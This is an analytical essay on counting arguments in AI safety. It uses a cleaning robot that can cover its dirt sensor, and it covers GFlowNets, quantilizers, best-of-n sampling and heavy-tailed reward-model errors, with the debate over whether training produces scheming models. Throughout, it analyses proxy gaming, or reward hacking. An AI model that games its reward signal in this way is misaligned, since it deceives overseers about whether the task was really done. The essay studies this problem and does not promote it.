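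GFlowNets are also useful when a proxy that is easy to compute stands in for a test that is hard to run. Bengio and colleagues cite a system that generates schedules for computations and estimates their running times with a proxy, because measuring them properly would require the target hardware. A varied set of candidates gives some protection against errors in the proxy, since they probably won't all score well because of the same error. The bypass share also matters much less when somebody checks the results. If the robot's designer could inspect the floor after each of five separate runs of its GFlowNet, the chance that at least one had cleaned it would be 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

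### Turning one count into the other

If each outcome has only one route, n(x) is always 1, so maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and GFlowNets reach the same outcomes with the same probabilities. This happens when a program writes a sequence from left to right and the finished sequence is the outcome. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the reward makes the two methods equivalent in general. Researchers had believed they were equivalent only when each outcome has one route.

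The change uses a backward policy, P_B, which gives each state a probability distribution over the states that could have come just before it. At every step from s to s′, the agent gets an additional reward of log P_B(s | s′). By the earlier argument, the probability of each route is now proportional to R(x) times the product of its backward probabilities. These products add up to 1 over all the routes to x, because tracing back from x must follow one of them. The total probability of ending at x is therefore proportional to R(x) and no longer depends on n(x).

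For the robot, we can choose the backward probabilities so that all the plans leading to an outcome are equally likely. In the five-step table, each of the 31 plans leading to the first outcome then gets a weight of 1/31, and each of the 105 leading to the last gets 1/105, so every outcome has a total weight of 1. This changes the maximum-entropy agent's bypass share from 106/237 to 1/2.

Tiapkin and colleagues' version requires an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1, unless the engineer multiplies the additional rewards by the bonus's weight. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) includes that factor in a more general theorem. It also shows that only the sum of the rewards along a route matters, so the agent can receive part of its score before the end.

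The correction also works in practice. Tiapkin and colleagues tested a maximum-entropy method with corrected rewards on several tasks, including a molecule-building task with about 10¹⁶ states. The method matched the reward distribution about as well as established GFlowNet methods, and on the molecule task it found a larger number of distinct groups of high-scoring molecules. They attribute worse results in earlier comparisons to missing corrections and the wrong entropy weights.

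*MIPS* (Sandhu, Sinha and Liu, 2026) changes the reward in a different way, dividing the reward for each run by the probability of its outcome, so that common outcomes earn less and rare ones earn more. Training stops favouring any outcome when R(x)/P(x) is the same for all of them, so that P(x) is proportional to R(x). An earlier version of the idea, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), estimates an outcome's probability from how often it occurs in a group of sampled runs. This works poorly when there are so many outcomes that most appear in a group once or not at all. *MIPS* instead estimates the outcome's probability by dividing the probability of the sampled run by a learned estimate of the run's probability given its outcome.

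They also tested what happens without that estimate, when the program divides the reward by the probability of the route alone. In the task, the agent starts in one corner of a square grid, moves one square at a time away from that corner in either direction, and can stop anywhere. On a grid 32 squares wide, they measured the distance between the agent's final distribution and the target on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.06 with the estimate and 0.91 without it.

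The number of routes to each outcome probably explains most of this difference, although Sandhu and colleagues don't calculate these numbers. By the same reasoning as for outcomes, dividing by the probability of the route should make each route's probability proportional to R(x), so the probability of ending at x again includes the factor n(x). Only one route ends in the starting corner, while about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ end in the opposite one, which is enough to outweigh any differences in reward on the grid.

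Specifying the reward more carefully doesn't settle whether an argument about proxies should count plans or outcomes. A maximum-entropy agent and a GFlowNet can receive the same score for every final state, but predicting how often each bypasses the goal may still require different counts. Both methods work as intended, so neither count is correct for optimizers in general.

### Agents that only maximize reward

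Ordinary reinforcement learning has no entropy bonus or flow condition to break the tie among the robot's 237 successful plans, so any mixture of them is optimal.

In practice, such agents often settle on very few outcomes. Sandhu and colleagues tested GRPO, a widely used training method that samples a group of runs and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. On a grid with four equally rewarding regions, the trained policy put almost all its probability on one region. In a task that builds molecules through chemical reactions, each GRPO-trained policy produced essentially one distinct molecule in 50,000 samples.

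An entropy bonus doesn't necessarily prevent this. On the grid, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning without a correction also concentrated on a single region. The formula n(x)R(x) would predict that, since vastly more routes lead to the region farthest from the start than to the others.

If the robot's training collapsed in the same way, the trained robot would bypass the goal almost always or almost never. A share of 45% or 50% could then describe at most how often separate training runs produce a robot that bypasses the goal, not how often a single robot does so. That frequency depends on how training amplifies small early differences between the runs, so counting outcomes or the routes to them doesn't determine it.

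## Is there a correct way of counting?

Each of the four units gives the right bypass share for some optimizer, but none does for every optimizer. Nobody can check which count applies to a system that hasn't been built or tested, so predicting its behavior requires a reason to prefer one count or to think that the choice makes no difference.

### Rejecting every count

If no way of counting is better than the others, a large bypass share under one of them may be no evidence. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes this argument about schemers. Belrose and Pope point out that indifference fails even for dice once we describe the results more finely. A falling die rotates in three dimensions, and someone indifferent among all its possible orientations would expect it to come to rest at a tilt. Indifference also fails under a coarser description, because any event either happens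 or doesn't and would therefore get a probability of 50%.

They argue against the claim that training will probably give AI systems hidden aims, and only part of their argument applies to options that raise a proxy. The point about descriptions applies fully, since the robot's shares change with the description just as the die's do. Their doubts about whether AI systems have definite inner goals don't matter here, because the robot can cover the sensor whether or not it has such goals.

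The parody applies only partly to proxy optimization. Its networks did well because the training examples and the unseen problems both followed the rule of addition. When the training signal comes from a proxy, a network that generalizes well will keep raising the proxy, perhaps by covering the sensor in every new room.

Belrose and Pope themselves expect proxies to fail under pressure. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many operation plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. As the number of plans grows, they expect the chosen plan to fool the classifier, for example by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They predict this bypass from how classifiers behave, without a counting argument. They use the example to argue that such a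 system still wouldn't scheme.

Carlsmith replied with an analogy in a comment on the essay. Suppose we know only that Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith would give a substantial probability to Chinese food. If we then learned that Bob spent some free time playing golf, in a city with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, counting would have misled us about his leisure, but we would learn little from that about what he ate. Similarly, Carlsmith argued, finding that networks don't memorize needn't change our expectations about schemers, unless someone identifies a preference in training that bears on both.

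He also asks what should replace indifference. If we know only that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, we may be inclined to suspect them all equally, even though the town, unlike a die, wasn't designed to make each outcome equally likely.

In the restaurant example, restaurants need customers, so 1,000 Chinese restaurants are evidence that people in the city, including Bob, like Chinese food. The number of plans that cover a sensor has no such connection with what an optimizer tends to choose. Plans also lack the kind of generally recognized unit that we use when we count the people in a town.

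Still, it is too strong to say that counting provides "no evidence" in the argument about proxies. If the robot has only one time step, covering the sensor is the only way to raise the reading, so the bypass share is 100% under every measure. Rejecting counts as evidence also doesn't show that a bad result is unlikely. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. They need evidence about training to support an estimate that low, and they offer some, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little.

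### Agreement among reasonable counts

Few cases are as clear as the robot with one time step, but it might be enough if all the reasonable measures agreed. The commenter on the 2026 essay that applies Bertrand's chord to AI takes this position on friendly goals. The commenter imagines every possible parameter setting of a language model with a quadrillion layers, and argues that some would produce a superintelligence but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would produce a friendly one.

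The essay's author objected that this only counts the counts, and replied that studying the process that actually produces AI systems would be better. The author also warned that describing a complicated mind only by its goals discards most of its structure, so proportions among goals may differ greatly from proportions among minds.

Whether nearly all ways of counting agree depends on which descriptions of the outcomes we include, as the robot example shows. Two of the four outcomes with a "clean" reading are bypasses. Suppose we split each bypass into m versions and each of the other two outcomes into n versions, where m and n can each be any whole number from 1 to 10, and treat all 100 combinations as equally reasonable. Bypasses are then a majority in 45 combinations, a minority in 45 and tied in 10. But dirt can lie in many patterns, so we might let m go up to 100 while keeping the limit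 of 10 for n. Bypasses are then a majority in 945 of the 1,000 combinations.

The commenter reasonably falls back on the claim that a count can justify concern before anyone has studied the process, just as a growing mole with blurred edges is worrying before a doctor examines it. However, the commenter also offers figures, admittedly invented on the spot, that put the chance of being friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ for a random superintelligent network, about 20% for one built from a pretrained language model, and perhaps 50% after further training. As the commenter acknowledges, the estimates in this example depend almost entirely on facts about training, and so very little on the count.

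### Symmetry

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to derive the right measure from the problem itself. He relied on symmetry, arguing that if a problem leaves some feature open, changing that feature shouldn't change the answer. Bertrand doesn't say where the circle is, how large it is or from which side we look at it, so the probabilities should stay the same if we move, enlarge or turn the circle.

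Suppose we throw long straws onto a floor with a circle on it and consider only those that land pointing north. Moving the circle east or west changes how far each of these straws passes from the circle's centre. If such moves don't change the probabilities, equal ranges of distance must be equally probable. The chord is longer than the triangle's side when it passes within half a radius of the centre, so the probability is 1/2. The same reasoning works for every other direction.

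Jaynes also claimed that the symmetric distribution is by far the most likely to appear in experiments, because it requires the least "skill". This argument is good for clumsy processes, such as throwing straws without aiming or the random actions of an untrained agent, but weak for a trained optimizer, because training makes an agent's choices depend on details that a clumsy process ignores.

Drory (2015) argues in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups* that symmetry doesn't single out one answer even for the chord problem, because Jaynes's method can produce every answer that the principle of indifference can. A review of the paper, *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015), describes another way of throwing the straws, by impaling them on darts. Drory concludes that Jaynes's method still depends on stating explicitly how one selects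 the chord.

A small change in the selection is enough. Suppose darts land evenly over a large floor, each carrying a long straw at a random angle. Of all the straws that cross the circle, half form a chord longer than the triangle's side, which is Jaynes's answer. If we keep only the straws whose darts land inside the circle, the proportion is

1/3 + √3/(2π),

or about 61%, because a longer chord gives a dart more places to land. The throws are the same, and both selection rules work the same way wherever the circle is and whatever its size.

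For the robot, a useful symmetry would have to exchange bypassing options with options that achieve the goal. Swapping the red and blue rolls of tape doesn't do this. It gives us a reason to weight the two rolls equally, but not to give them any particular combined weight compared with the mop. Similarly, any change that leaves the final floor and the final reading as they were can only exchange bypasses with other bypasses, so it can't determine the bypass share.

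Shuffling the robot's controls can do more. Suppose its program outputs the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and an engineer connects them at random to mopping, covering and waiting. If the engineer reconnects them before each of the five steps, all 243 plans are equally likely whatever the program outputs, and the bypass share is 106/237. If the engineer connects them only once, the share depends on the program:

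| Program's output | Bypass share over all ways of connecting the controls |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1/3 |

Symmetry therefore supports the plan count if someone actually shuffles the controls before every step. If they shuffle only once, the symmetry still holds, but it doesn't determine which way of counting is correct.

A shuffle can exchange plans with plans or outcomes with outcomes, but it can't turn actions into outcomes. We also can't require both plans and outcomes to be interchangeable, because if the robot's plans all have equal weight, the four successful outcomes have weights in the ratio 31:75:26:105. Shackel argues that chords have no natural measure until someone matches them to something measurable. His point applies here too, because we have to decide what the symmetry acts on before we can use it.

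### Counting at the level that explains the others

The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests using explanation to decide which way of counting is correct. In a passage from *Paradox Lost* that Belrose and Pope quote, he says that if X explains Y, the initial probabilities for Y must come from those for X or from something more basic. We should therefore apply the principle of indifference only at the more basic level.

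A puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen shows the appeal of this idea. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the probability that a cube has sides shorter than half a metre is 1/2, but if we treat all volumes as equally likely, it is 1/8. If a saw cuts each cube to a set length, the length explains the volume, so Huemer's rule supports 1/2. If a machine instead pours a set amount of metal into an adjustable mould, the volume explains the length, so the rule supports 1/8.

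Huemer's rule seems to favour counting plans over counting outcomes, because the robot's actions explain how the floor ends up. Counting plans gives a bypass share of 45%. But the robot's policy explains its actions, and counting deterministic state-only policies gives 67%. If the policy is a neural network, its parameters explain the policy, and training explains the parameters. The rule therefore gives us a reason to keep moving towards the process that produced the robot, and the share can change at every level.

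The choice of outcome can also explain the actions. A car's navigation system, for example, starts with a destination and works out the turns. Similarly, if the robot's program picks one of the four successful outcomes at random and then computes a plan that leads there, the bypass share is 50%.

Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they think many people who worry about schemers implicitly hold something like it. Suppose an AI system stored its goal in a slot and had a separate engine that could pursue any goal placed there. The goal would then explain the system's behaviour, so it might be legitimate to apply indifference to goals but not to behaviour. The argument about schemers would still work, but the parody about memorizing networks would fail.

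Belrose and Pope respond that training is unlikely to produce such a slot. They cite Beren Millidge's point that a system able to pursue any goal must keep a lot of information that is useless for its actual goal. Carlsmith says he hasn't heard much reason to accept Huemer's rule. He adds that explicit goals do explain behaviour in an ordinary sense, as when someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there.

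Neither side of that dispute helps much with proxies, where the options are things an optimizer does rather than its goals. The more useful result is that the chain of explanations leads back to randomness in the training setup. Engineers draw a network's initial parameters from a distribution they chose, and they often shuffle the training examples too. The random number generator supplies the probabilities at that level, so nobody needs the principle of indifference.

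### Taking the measure from the process

We could therefore weight each option by the probability that the actual process selects it. Premise 2, which compares the optimizer's choice to a draw from the options, is then true by definition. All the uncertainty is now about premise 1, which becomes an empirical claim about that process.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls the direct step from "there are more schemers" to "training probably selects a schemer" the "strict counting argument". The most natural way to justify this step is to assume that training is equally likely to select each individual model that gets high reward. Carlsmith doubts that this is a good approximation, because schemers differ from other models in ways that might affect which model training selects. Similarly, if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well eat it even where there are ten Chinese restaurants for every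 Mexican one. If we don't know what Bob prefers, it is tempting to spread our probability over cuisines instead of restaurants, which changes the unit we count.

Carlsmith also warns that counts don't account for selection. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet people build cars. He supposes, for example, that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps can overcome that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps.

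Because of these doubts, Carlsmith prefers the hazy argument that there are lots of ways to end up with a schemer. The number of goals still matters in this argument. A model could in principle play along with training so that its developers get raises, but he wouldn't give that possibility much weight without a special reason, since so few goals would lead to it.

Carlsmith also discusses a count that depends on where training starts. Training changes a model gradually, so it may settle on the nearest model that earns the maximum reward. Similarly, if Bob has ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles of his house, the nearest one is probably Chinese. If the locations are independent and similarly spread out, the probability is 100/110, or about 91%. Carlsmith notes that the inference is weaker if the Chinese restaurants are all in the same neighbourhood. If they all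 share one building, they make up only one of eleven locations, and the probability falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

This matters for counts of proxy-raising options because such options often come in clusters. With twenty colours of tape, the robot has twenty ways to cover the sensor, all about equally far from its initial behaviour. The extra colours would greatly increase the bypass share of a program that picks actions at random, but they make almost no difference to a process that stops at the nearest success. For that process, how much an option adds depends on whether the process could find it without also being close to the others.

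The missing measure is also a problem for *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), which makes a different argument. In the paper's models, researchers deploy an agent only if its values pass a test of similarity to human values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues prove that values that pass the test can still lead to the worst possible outcome if the agent optimizes hard enough. In one model, this is true however strict the test is, as long as it tolerates some error.

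Cross and colleagues point out that these proofs show that such values exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. To estimate that likelihood, they would need a probability distribution over the values an agent might acquire. They consider giving simpler functions more weight, because there is evidence that training favours them. But those weights, like the weights of plans, depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, so Cross and colleagues would first need to know which machine corresponds to the training process.

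An obvious objection to taking the measure from the process is that counting then adds little. Anyone who can run the process a thousand times can observe how often it bypasses the goal. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, one participant defends counting arguments in which simpler goals get more weight, and another raises a version of this objection by asking what counting contributes once the weights differ. If a coin comes up heads in 600 of 1,000 flips, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The first participant replies that we can still count, as long as we multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probability.

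That is correct, but the argument then depends on the weights. Counting is still useful when we know the weights and can't easily run the process. For a robot that picks its actions at random, the fraction 106/237 lets us avoid running thousands of trials. More often, we have a count under one measure and only a rough idea of how the real process differs from it.

### How far the odds can move

A rough idea is sometimes enough. Take two measures on the same set of proxy-raising options. Suppose that every option's weight under the second measure is at least m times and at most M times its weight under the first, where m is greater than zero. Let B be the total weight of the bypassing options under the first measure and G the total weight of the others, and let B′ and G′ be the same totals under the second. Adding up the options gives

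B′ ≤ M·B and G′ ≥ m·G,

and therefore

B′/G′ ≤ (M/m) · (B/G).

Swapping m and M gives the lower limit, (m/M) · (B/G), so switching measures can multiply or divide the odds of a bypass by at most M/m. The odds reach the upper limit if every bypassing option has the ratio M and every other option has the ratio m, for example when we split only the bypassing options. The million-fold change that the invariance theorem allows for two ten-bit interpreters is another case of this limit.

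We can use this to test how robust premise 1 is. A majority of bypasses under the first measure is certain to remain a majority under the second only if the odds of a bypass under the first measure are greater than M/m.

| Largest possible change in the odds (M/m) | Bypass share needed to guarantee a majority |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 66.7% |
| 10 | More than 90.9% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% |
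| 1,000,000 | More than 99.9999% |

The robot's outcome count fails the test. With five steps, the four successful outcomes have between 26 and 105 plans each, so M/m, the ratio of the largest number to the smallest, is about 4. The outcome count gives even odds, so the plan share could be anything from about 20% to 80%. With twenty steps, M/m is about 3,300 and the range is 0.03% to 99.97%. Each additional step multiplies M/m by about 1.5, because the number of plans that both clean the floor and cover the sensor grows about as fast as 3ᵀ, while the number of plans for the rarest outcomes grows only as fast as 2ᵀ.

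The difference between two measures on the same plans can also grow exponentially with the length of the plans. If we replace the robot that picks each action with probability 1/3 with one that mops with probability 1/2 and covers or waits with probability 1/4 each, every mopping step multiplies a plan's weight by 3/2 and every other step multiplies it by 3/4. The ratio M/m of the largest overall factor to the smallest is therefore 2⁵ = 32 for five-step plans and 2²⁰, more than a million, for twenty-step plans.

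The problem is worse for long texts. Suppose two language models are so similar that one's probability for any next token is always between 0.99 and 1.01 times the other's. Over 1,000 tokens, M/m can still reach (1.01/0.99)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 485 million. So a claim that most long plans bypass the goal may become false after even a small change in how a system chooses each step, unless the initial odds are enormous.

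The actual change may be much smaller than the limit. With five steps, the robot that mops half the time has a bypass share of 18%, compared with 45% for the robot that chooses evenly. The odds fall by a factor of 3.7, while the limit is 32. The new odds equal the old odds times the average ratio of new weight to old among the bypassing options, divided by the average ratio among the others, where both averages use the old weights. Two measures can therefore give individual options very different weights and still produce the same bypass share, if the average ratio is the same in both groups.

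A researcher can sometimes estimate these averages without sampling from the second process. For example, they could sample answers from one language model, check which bypass the goal, and compute each answer's probability under another model. For long answers, the ratios between the two models' probabilities may vary so much that a few samples dominate the result, so this works best when the models are similar or the answers are short.

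The test gives no guarantee if the second measure assigns zero weight to some of the options, because m is then zero. In a railway example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two switches, and one of their four combined settings makes two trains crash. The agent's values match those of its designers for the three safe settings, but it gives the crash the highest score. With twenty switches there would be 1,048,576 settings. A test on randomly chosen settings would almost never reveal a disagreement about one of them, even though an agent that always picks the highest-scoring setting would cause the crash every time.

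## How strong selection changes what the count is worth

Most of the bypass shares so far describe an optimizer that is weaker than the railway agent and stops drawing options once the proxy rises. A stronger optimizer keeps looking for options that score higher, so the relevant quantity is the bypass share above a threshold t, which is the weight of the bypassing options that score at least t divided by the weight of all options that score at least t. The threshold rises with the optimizer's strength.

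### The robot's best plans

If the robot's score is only its final reading, all 237 successful plans tie, and 106 of them bypass the goal. Searching further after the first success can't raise the score. Suppose instead that the robot gets a point for each of the five steps after which the reading is "clean". Plans that change the reading sooner then score higher.

| Minimum score | Plans | Bypassing plans | Bypass share |
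|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237 | 106 | 45% |
| 2 | 228 | 101 | 44% |
| 3 | 207 | 92 | 44% |
| 4 | 162 | 76 | 47% |
| 5 | 81 | 48 | 59% |

The 81 plans in the last row are the ones that begin by covering the sensor. The floor stays dirty in the 2⁴ + 4 × 2³ = 48 of them that have fewer than two moppings among the other four actions. The share hardly changes until the last row, so checking only the lower thresholds would have given little warning.

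Small changes to the score matter far more than the threshold does:

| What the score rewards | Best plans | Bypassing plans among them |
|---|---|---|
| The final reading | 237 | 106 (45%) |
| The readings after all five steps | 81 | 48 (59%) |
| The readings after all five steps, less a tiny cost for each mopping or covering | 1 | 1 (100%) |
| The final reading, less a tiny cost for each covering | 26 | 0 (0%) |

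In the third row, the only best plan is to cover the sensor and then wait four times. In the fourth, the best plans are those that mop at least twice and never cover the sensor. The best plans are the same whether the penalty is a hundredth of a point or a billionth, because a perfect maximizer responds to any difference.

When only one plan is best, the weighting of plans doesn't matter as long as the best one has some weight. The second row has ties, and there counting plans gives a share of 59%, while counting deterministic state-only policies gives 89%, because 216 of the 243 policies that begin by covering leave the floor dirty. With the tiny penalty for effort, both counts give 100%. Cross and colleagues use the same fact. They call an agent's values catastrophic only if optimizing them leads to the worst outcome from every starting distribution that gives weight to all states. Values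 meet this condition if a single state scores highest and is also the worst one for people.

So Bertrand's problem disappears for a perfect maximizer with a unique optimum, but so does the support that counting gave to the argument. Someone who still expects a bypass has to argue from the objective, for example that bypasses usually take less time or fewer resources than doing the job. That is often plausible, and it is true of the robot. But it is a claim about time and resources, and it would be just as strong if there were only one way to bypass and a million ways to clean.

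Counting objectives instead of plans also runs into Bertrand's problem, because the result depends on which quantities we treat as uniformly distributed. Suppose the only reading that counts is the final one, and the objective subtracts a small penalty c for each covering and m for each mopping. The robot does best by covering once if c is less than 2m, and by mopping twice if c is more than 2m. If we treat all values of c and m between 0 and some small limit as equally likely, covering is best with probability 3/4. If we instead treat all values of the ratio c/m between 0 and 10 as equally likely, that probability is 1/5.

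No real optimizer is perfect, and an imperfect one may not distinguish scores that differ by a hundredth of a point. Cross and colleagues give the example of a Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each option's initial weight by e^(k × score), where k measures optimizing power. If the robot's five readings count and each mopping or covering lowers the score by 0.01, a Boltzmann optimizer that starts from equal weights bypasses the goal 61% of the time at k = 10, 80% at k = 100 and almost always at k = 1,000. At k = 10, the tie among 81 plans still more or less determines the result, so counting is useful.

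### Sampling from the top of a base distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting an optimizer's strength. Her design, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution over actions, ranks the actions by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, so that the system behaves like a compromise between a person and a maximizer.

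If the base distribution gives the robot's 243 plans equal weight and all five readings count, a quantilizer with q = 2/3 bypasses the goal 47% of the time and one with q = 1/3 does so 59% of the time. With the tiny penalty for effort, the nine best plans all bypass the goal, so a quantilizer with q = 1/27 does so 100% of the time.

A 0.1-quantilizer chooses only from the top tenth of the base distribution, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was. If costs are never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution. For q = 0.01 the factor is 100. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit costs in this way. A commenter under *explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, because developers already penalize language models for straying from a base policy.

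So if the base distribution bypasses the goal with probability b, a quantilizer does so with probability at most b/q. For a robot that acts at random, b is 106/243, and at q = 1/3 the limit is useless because it exceeds 1. If the base distribution instead copies human cleaners who cover the sensor once in 10,000 jobs, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cover it at most once in 1,000 jobs, but one with q = 1/10,000 could cover it every time.

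A human base distribution may help. According to *when to use quantilization*, people who specify a reward may forget to penalize some failures, but they will probably remember to penalize the mistakes they often make themselves. The failures missing from the reward should therefore be rare in human behaviour.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend strongly on the base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. If a harm requires a particular choice in each of ten rounds, and a 0.1-quantilizer makes each choice separately, the harm could become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution.

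Developers widely use a similar method, best-of-n sampling, with language models. They draw n answers, score each with a proxy, and keep the highest-scoring one. A bypassing answer can be kept only if the model produces it, so the probability of a bypass is at most n times b, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by its KL divergence from the base distribution. This is the average of log(new probability / old probability), where the average uses the new probabilities. For best-of-n they commonly use the formula

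log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives about 3.2 for n = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper limit. It is close to the true value when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. If half of the base distribution's weight is on a single best answer, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. For the robot with only a final reading, it never exceeds log(243/237), or about 0.025. Taking the best of a thousand plans there sounds like strong selection, but it does almost nothing.

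### Where the bypasses rank

Suppose 1% of the base distribution's weight is on options that bypass the goal and all the others achieve it. If the bypasses have the same distribution of scores as the other options, best-of-n picks one 1% of the time, whatever n is. If they all score higher than everything else, it picks one with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10% for n = 10, 63% for n = 100 and more than 99.99% for n = 1,000. If they all score lower than everything else, it almost never picks one. The overall share is 1% in all three cases, so we can't predict from it alone how often best-of-n will pick a bypass.

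Best-of-n depends on scores only through their ranks. If u is an option's rank in the base distribution, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, the winner's rank has density

n·uⁿ⁻¹.

The best of n = 64 draws comes from the top 1% of the distribution nearly half the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that n draws mostly test the top 1/n of the distribution, so a defect in the top 0.1% has little effect until n is around 1,000.

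Gui and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the base distribution fixed. A language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and a reward model scored them. When the reward model was given both question and answer, the top-scoring answer was correct most often at n = 64, with no statistically clear fall after that. When it was given only the answers, the proportion correct was highest at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The answers were the same in both cases, so the number of wrong ones couldn't have caused the difference. The missing question may not have caused it either, because the fall was no longer clear when they masked the question but kept the usual chat format.

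In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n to the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize. They state a theorem that, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once.

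This claims too much. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of a base distribution misses the goal, the next 49% achieves it, the next 0.99% misses it and the top 0.01% achieves it. The chance of success is 49% with one draw, 92% with five, 10% with 1,000 and more than 99.99% with 100,000, so it turns twice. Gui and colleagues' version of the theorem is safer because it allows no more turns than there are in the curve relating an option's rank to its average true reward. That curve also turns twice in this example. Where there is only one turn, both papers recommend stopping near it.

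### Heavy-tailed errors

The effect of selecting for very high proxy scores depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. We can write an option's proxy score as its true value plus an error. The error's distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. A normal distribution (the bell curve) is light-tailed.

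Suppose half of all options achieve the goal and have value 1, and the other half miss it and have value 0. The table gives the proportion of options at each score that miss the goal. The first three kinds of error are independent of the value. In the last column, the error's standard deviation is 1 for options that achieve the goal and 2 for those that miss it.

| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error (exponential tails) | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | Normal error, wider for options that miss the goal |
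|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 27% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 1% | 27% | 32% | 98% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 27% | 45% | Almost 100% |
| Limit at very high scores | 0% | 27% | 50% | 100% |

Gui and colleagues prove general versions of all four limits for bounded true values. With light-tailed errors, an extreme score is good evidence that the option achieves the goal. With heavy-tailed errors, the score at first carries some information, but an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, so the proportion returns to 50%, as in the base distribution. In this case, the share in the bulk does predict the share at the top, although the relevant bulk includes options that don't raise the proxy at all.

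*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for unbounded values. The paper considers all options whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold, which they say could model an agent that takes random acceptable actions. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to that of the base distribution. They call this "catastrophic" in the sense that optimization achieves nothing, not that it makes things worse. If the error is independent but its tail falls faster than any exponential, the average true value grows without limit.

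Their other main result concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to score well on a reward model trained on human judgments. Developers usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep the trained model where the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues show that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

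Suppose the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Rewards above 10,000 then have a probability of 10⁻¹². If a new policy raises this to 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises from 1.5 to about 16.5, while its KL divergence from the old policy is only about 0.02. Its behavior is unchanged in 999 cases out of 1,000, so it can achieve the goal at most 0.1 percentage points more often.

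This result needs no independence assumption, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow, in which case the true value could grow too.

Independence is the weakest assumption in the reassuring results. It fails completely for the robot, because the sensor is wrong only when the floor is dirty and covered. Kwa and colleagues think it also fails for language models, and that this explains why earlier experiments found that quality fell under strong optimization.

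Later work examines the dependence more closely. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where too much optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which one applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds an example in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. In that example, optimizing the proxy drives the true value to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The last column of the table illustrates a similar point with normal errors. Knowing how heavy the tail is doesn't help much unless one also knows which options have the large errors.

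### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues investigated whether real reward models have heavy tails. They couldn't observe the errors directly, so they measured the rewards, reasoning that light-tailed rewards are strong evidence of light-tailed errors. They examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha.

They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. They compared the rewards with normal and exponential distributions, and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly a tail falls. The small model's rewards for random text looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's rewards for Llama's text. The distribution of Starling's rewards for random text was ambiguous.

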